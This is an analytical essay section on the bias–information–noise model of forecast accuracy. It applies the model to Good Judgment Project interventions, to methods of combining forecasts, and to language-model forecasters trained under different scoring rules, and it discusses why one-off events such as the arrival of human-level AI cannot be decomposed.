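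It is much less clear why the interventions reduced noise. Satopää and colleagues suggest that training taught people to tell probabilities apart. A forecaster who knows that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, should use the numbers more consistently. Working in teams may have made people more careful, because a forecaster loses status by making an extreme forecast in the wrong direction. The researchers also suggest that noise is easier to reduce than bias, because forecasters can reduce noise just by avoiding extreme forecasts, while correcting bias requires finding the right base rate for topics as different as UN arms embargoes and the Nikkei index.

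These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and GJP had designed the interventions with other aims. Satopää and colleagues themselves warn against hindsight bias and ask which parts of each intervention produced its effect. The experiments can't show this because each intervention combined several elements.

Selection also makes the effect of tracking harder to interpret. Satopää and colleagues note that a noisy forecaster could not have qualified as a superforecaster. Because noise affects the score so much, choosing people by score mostly selects those with little noise, whether or not elite teams then reduce it further.

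The result for training is surprising partly because the model counts overconfidence as noise. A tutorial that reduced overconfidence would have done what GJP intended, but the improvement would appear in the model as a reduction in noise.

But vocabulary probably isn't the whole explanation. In the earlier example of a consistently overconfident forecaster, correcting the overconfidence removed 0.21 of noise and also 0.15 of apparent information. Training individuals removed the same amount of noise but left information unchanged. Either most of that noise didn't come from consistent overconfidence, or training added enough real information to offset the loss. The overestimation of change also went uncorrected, and it is a bias under either meaning of the word.

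### The 50-25-25 rule

In the 2021 paper, Satopää and colleagues imagined a treatment that made the control group's forecasts perfect, with no bias, no noise and full information, and divided the resulting gain in accuracy among the three components. Reducing noise accounted for 49% to 56% of the gain, reducing bias for 17% to 35%, and increasing information for 15% to 27%. They rounded these shares to 50-25-25 and concluded that reducing noise is about twice as effective as reducing bias or increasing information. The best-known version of the finding is a rule of thumb that applies this split to improvements in accuracy generally, rather than to the hypothetical change to perfect forecasts.

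For the untrained individuals in the last comparison, the share for noise is 55%, but according to the formula, removing only their noise, while leaving their bias and limited information unchanged, would lower their expected score by 40%, from 0.245 to 0.148. The share is higher because it also counts orders in which the forecasters gain full information before they lose their noise, and noise does more damage once they have that information.

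The change of meaning appeared as early as INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, which Satopää himself wrote about four years after the tournaments and before the paper came out. It presented 50-25-25 as a rule of thumb for the improvements that GJP had achieved. After the paper's release, Commoncog repeated the figures as the breakdown "across all interventions", alongside a table of the actual contributions. Morgan Stanley's *How to Reduce the Sources of Forecasting Error*, written for investors, used the same numbers to explain the gap between superforecasters and regular forecasters.

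How wrong this is depends on the comparison:

| | Noise | Bias | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular rule | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Training individuals | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Teaming trained forecasters | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 51% | 30% | 19% |

Morgan Stanley's version is close to the estimates for superforecasters, but it does not hold for all three interventions, because training produced almost no gain in information. A company that bought a short course hoping a quarter of the benefit would come from better information would probably be disappointed.

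### How forecasters received the finding

Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Mellers co-founded, took the result as support for its superforecasters. Its *Want better forecasting?* attributed the superforecasters' greatest advantage to a disciplined process that reduces noise. The disciplined process is an inference, because the model uses only forecasts and outcomes. In another notice, the company described the best forecasters as about half as noisy as the rest of the crowd. In the 2021 estimates, superforecasters have a bit less than half the noise of regular trained teams and about a quarter of the noise of untrained individuals.

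That notice announced a "Noise Challenge" for 2022, which the company ran with Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*. Participants were to forecast about 15 yes/no questions alone, then forecast them again a week or so later after seeing the crowd's forecasts and reasons. Comparing the two rounds would show how much people's forecasts changed after they saw the crowd's. But a week's news would change them too, and 15 questions are far fewer than the 87 in the smallest BIN comparison.

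Commoncog drew a stronger conclusion, that people will get better results by targeting noise than by targeting cognitive biases. It treated the finding as support for Kahneman's view that individuals can do little about their own biases. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the training that reduced noise was a course about cognitive biases, and nobody compared it with a course designed to reduce noise. The result is a reason to test such a course, but it doesn't show that the existing one had the wrong target.

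The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Forecasting Accuracy* stayed closer to the paper on this point, concluding that training works almost entirely by reducing noise, while teaming also adds information at short horizons and reduces bias at long ones.

No research group independent of the model's developers appears to have published an application of it to other human forecasts, although the GJP data and the BINtools software are public. The 2022 follow-up by Satopää and colleagues has the same four authors as the original paper and also uses forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. Apart from the small prisoner's dilemma pilot, the published findings about human forecasters come from geopolitical questions.

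## What the model shows about crowds and AI forecasters

The comparisons so far have been between individual forecasters, but an organisation usually acts on a single number that combines many people's forecasts. In their 2022 follow-up, Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to methods of combining GJP forecasts. They treated each method as a forecaster and compared it with the individuals whose forecasts it combined.

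### What averaging gains and loses

Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Thirty days before resolution, averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise enough to improve the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also added bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05.

The added bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasters misread it by the same amount in opposite directions on the model's unlimited scale. One might say 99.6% and the other 74%. Their average is 87%, because the first forecaster had almost no room to go higher. Averaging pulls low probabilities up in the same way, so averages end up too close to 50%. Adding people doesn't help, since the same limits apply to their forecasts.

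A simple remedy is to average on the unlimited scale by converting each probability p to its probit (the number x for which Φ(x) = p), averaging the probits and converting the result back to a probability. This gives 95% in the example. In the GJP data, averaging probits reduced noise while leaving bias and information roughly unchanged. Dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging also removes most of the added bias, but there is no principled way to decide in advance how many to drop.

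Any average of forecasts treats all disagreement as noise, so it underuses information that only some people have. Suppose two people start from 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but someone who knew both clues would say 84%, because multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9.

Satopää's regularised Bayesian aggregator is designed to recover this information. It uses a BIN model without the bias term to estimate how much of the forecasters' disagreement might come from their having different clues. It then usually pushes the combined forecast away from a starting probability, which the researchers set at 50% because GJP had not routinely asked forecasters for their own. For untrained individuals, about half of the aggregator's gain came from less noise, and the rest from less bias and more information. Bias fell, even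 though the aggregator doesn't model it, because the individuals' forecasts were on the whole too close to 50%. But if about half of the questions had ended in change, pushing forecasts away from 50% would have had little effect on bias.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also improved all three components. They improved bias and information more than the Bayesian aggregator did, and had the largest total gain of any method that needs no record of past performance. But this result comes from two markets in a single year.

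When past outcomes are available, a simpler option is recalibration, which shifts and stretches the average probit to fit those outcomes. In the most complex method that Satopää and colleagues tested, recalibration accounted for almost all of the bias reduction and most of the added information, and recalibration alone did about as well as the full method. At long horizons it sometimes added noise, probably because it fit chance patterns as if they were information.

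For superforecasters, no method was clearly better than averaging, which suggests most of their remaining disagreement was noise. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, who share what they find, the Bayesian aggregator did worse than the probit average because it attributed too much of their disagreement to different clues. The best method therefore depends on why forecasters disagree. The same problem arises when a language model answers one question many times from the same evidence.

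### Training a language model under five scoring rules

The August 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues appears to be the only published study that applies the BIN model to AI forecasters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved yes/no questions and tested it on another 965. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and had forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days.

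For each question, the language model received summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date. One question, dated 3 December 2025, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026, and came with ten summaries about the negotiations. During training, the language model wrote eight answers to each question, each ending in a probability. The training procedure scored the probabilities against the outcome and made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored better than the average of the eight.

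The researchers repeated the training with five scoring rules. All five are strictly proper, so in theory they reward the same honest forecast, but they differ in how strongly they punish particular errors. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an event happens, the difference in score between forecasts of 1% and 10% is about ten times the difference between forecasts of 40% and 50% under this rule, but only about one and a half times under the Brier rule. The spherical rule also varies smoothly across the range. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

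The untrained version had a Brier score of 0.1861. The table shows the scores after training and how much each component contributed, as a percentage of the untrained version's expected score. A negative number means the component made the score worse.

| Training rule | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
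| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

All five improvements over the untrained version were statistically significant. Bias reduction was the largest component under every rule, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8), and made up 58% to 78% of the net gain. In the human comparisons, noise reduction was always the largest component.

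The training data probably explain much of this difference. About 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", as did 28.5% of the test questions, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. The trained versions could learn from thousands of outcomes how often such questions resolve "yes". GJP's tutorial advised people to look for base rates but gave them nothing comparable. For this reason, and because no human group answered the same questions, the result doesn't show that language models are less noisy than people.

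Logarithmic training reduced noise the most. The posterior probability that this version had less noise was close to 1 in comparisons with each of the other four trained versions. Brier training added the most information, but its lead over Beta(8,8) was only 0.02 percentage points. Since every version read the same summaries, more information here means that forecasts followed outcomes more closely.

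To check whether these differences were due to chance in a single training run, Turtel and colleagues trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made during training). The Brier version lost its small lead in accuracy, with an average Brier score of 0.1662 against 0.1651 for the logarithmic version. The differences in bias, information and noise remained. Compared with logarithmic training, Brier training gained 2.5% of the expected score through information but lost 2.3% through noise and 1.2% through bias. The posterior probability of each difference was above 0.999.

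However, the extra information that the BIN model reports after Brier training may partly reflect greater confidence. Across the three runs, both versions ranked events equally well. An event that happened had about a 74% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that did not. If Brier training had only spread the forecasts more widely, without improving their order, the BIN model would still have reported more information and more noise, as it does for a consistently overconfident forecaster. The Brier-trained runs were also less well calibrated, which fits this explanation. In the main experiment, though, the Brier version ranked events slightly better, at 75.1% against 74.1%.

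The experiment covers one language model and one data set, and the comparison of all five rules uses one training run per rule. The researchers used the same training settings for every rule, although each might work best with different settings. Beta(8,8) answers were about seven times as long as spherical ones, so the rules did not use equal amounts of computing. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, an AI forecasting company whose software produced the questions.

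### Repeated answers are not a crowd

In the main analysis, Turtel and colleagues used five answers per question from each version, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. This setting makes word choice partly random, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities. They also ran the analysis with the median of the five answers.

Taking the median improved the untrained version's Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788 and the Brier-trained version's from 0.1648 to 0.1610. These gains are much smaller than the 0.05 gain from averaging untrained people's forecasts, although the questions and the number of forecasts differed.

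Repeated answers from one model differ only because of random sampling. If GPT-OSS-120B gives too much weight to officials' optimism about a ceasefire, all five of its answers will probably be too high, and so will their median. People differ in what they have read, which historical cases they know and how they use probabilities. Some would discount the officials' statements and others would not, so averaging their forecasts can cancel part of the error.

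In the BIN model, noise includes both this chance variation and misreadings that change direction between questions, so Turtel and colleagues could estimate noise even from one answer per question.

With medians, the noise contribution of logarithmic training fell from 2.6% to 1.3%, so some of the noise that this training removed was probably chance variation that a median would have reduced anyway. The information contribution of Brier training was almost unchanged at 3.9%. Bias reduction remained the largest component for four rules, but for Beta(8,8) it fell to 1.9%, below information at 3.5%. The noise contributions of the spherical and both beta rules were negative.

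Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may be useful when someone can combine many of its forecasts, while a less noisy one is better when people act on single forecasts. Combining forecasts helps only with noise that differs between them. Turtel and colleagues also propose combining versions of a forecaster trained under different rules, but haven't tested whether those versions make different mistakes.

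### Averaging models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies may be less like a crowd than they seem, because their errors can be similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

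If k forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of one forecaster. For three forecasters with r = 0.77, this is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, but by this formula that is the limit as the number of equally correlated models grows.

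Averaging forecasts does not cancel biases in the same direction. All three models overestimate the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average is 11 points too high.

Shared ignorance and shared misreadings both raise the correlation between forecasters' errors, so the correlation of 0.77 does not mean that the models share 77% of their noise. In the coin game, two people who always forecast 25% have no noise, but their errors are perfectly correlated because neither knows how the coins will land. The BIN model could help to separate shared ignorance from shared misreadings, because it has parameters for how similar forecasters' interpretations are, but Spiro did not use it. The study also used older models without web search, on events that had already happened.

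Forecasters can also share errors by copying. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), found that when GPT-4.5's prompt included prediction-market forecasts, its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A forecaster that copies a market takes on the market's information, bias and noise, so averaging their forecasts adds almost nothing to accuracy.

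The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals still led the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer tournament, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance.

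That tournament also shows the limits of adding forecasters. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that accuracy began to decline once a team had more than about ten bots. Weaker bots and shared errors could both contribute to these results, but neither report split the scores into bias, information and noise. When Metaculus attributes differences between search tools to "noise", it means luck in the scores, which is not what the BIN model measures.

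### Why a single forecast cannot be split

The BIN model cannot estimate how much bias and noise there is in forecasts of a one-off event, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Suppose a large group of experts gives the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040. Their answers centre on 50%, and about two thirds fall between 24% and 76%. If the event is a close call, experts who each have half of all the relevant information, though not the same half, and no noise would give this spread of forecasts. Experts with no information and a noise of 0.5 would give the same spread.

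Over many questions, the first group's average would lean towards what happened, while the second group's would stay near 50%. We couldn't see this difference from a single question. Very large disagreements imply some noise, and the Bayesian aggregator uses this to set a minimum, but we can't tell from them how much more noise there is. Bias is even harder to estimate, since experts could agree perfectly and still all expect human-level AI twenty years too early. It is measured against a base rate, which we can't calculate without outcomes.

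Waiting to see when human-level AI arrives would supply only one outcome. Splitting the forecast into questions about 2035, 2040 and 2045 would not solve the problem, because the answers depend on one another. If human-level AI exists by 2035, the other two answers are also "yes". In their 2021 paper, Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". Their simulations used between 10 and 200 questions, and the estimates became more precise with more questions.

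Researchers could instead measure the same experts on short-term AI questions, such as next quarter's benchmark scores. They would have to assume that the results carry over to forecasts decades ahead, although the mix of bias, information and noise changed even within 60 days in the GJP data. For longer horizons, the 2022 study recommends giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits. But its longest horizon was 60 days, and human-level AI has no obvious base rate.

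AI forecasters face the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less conventional questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on the same blog (Astral Codex Ten), asked two commercial systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a probability of 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The two AI forecasts are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because systems built on similar language models may make the same mistake.
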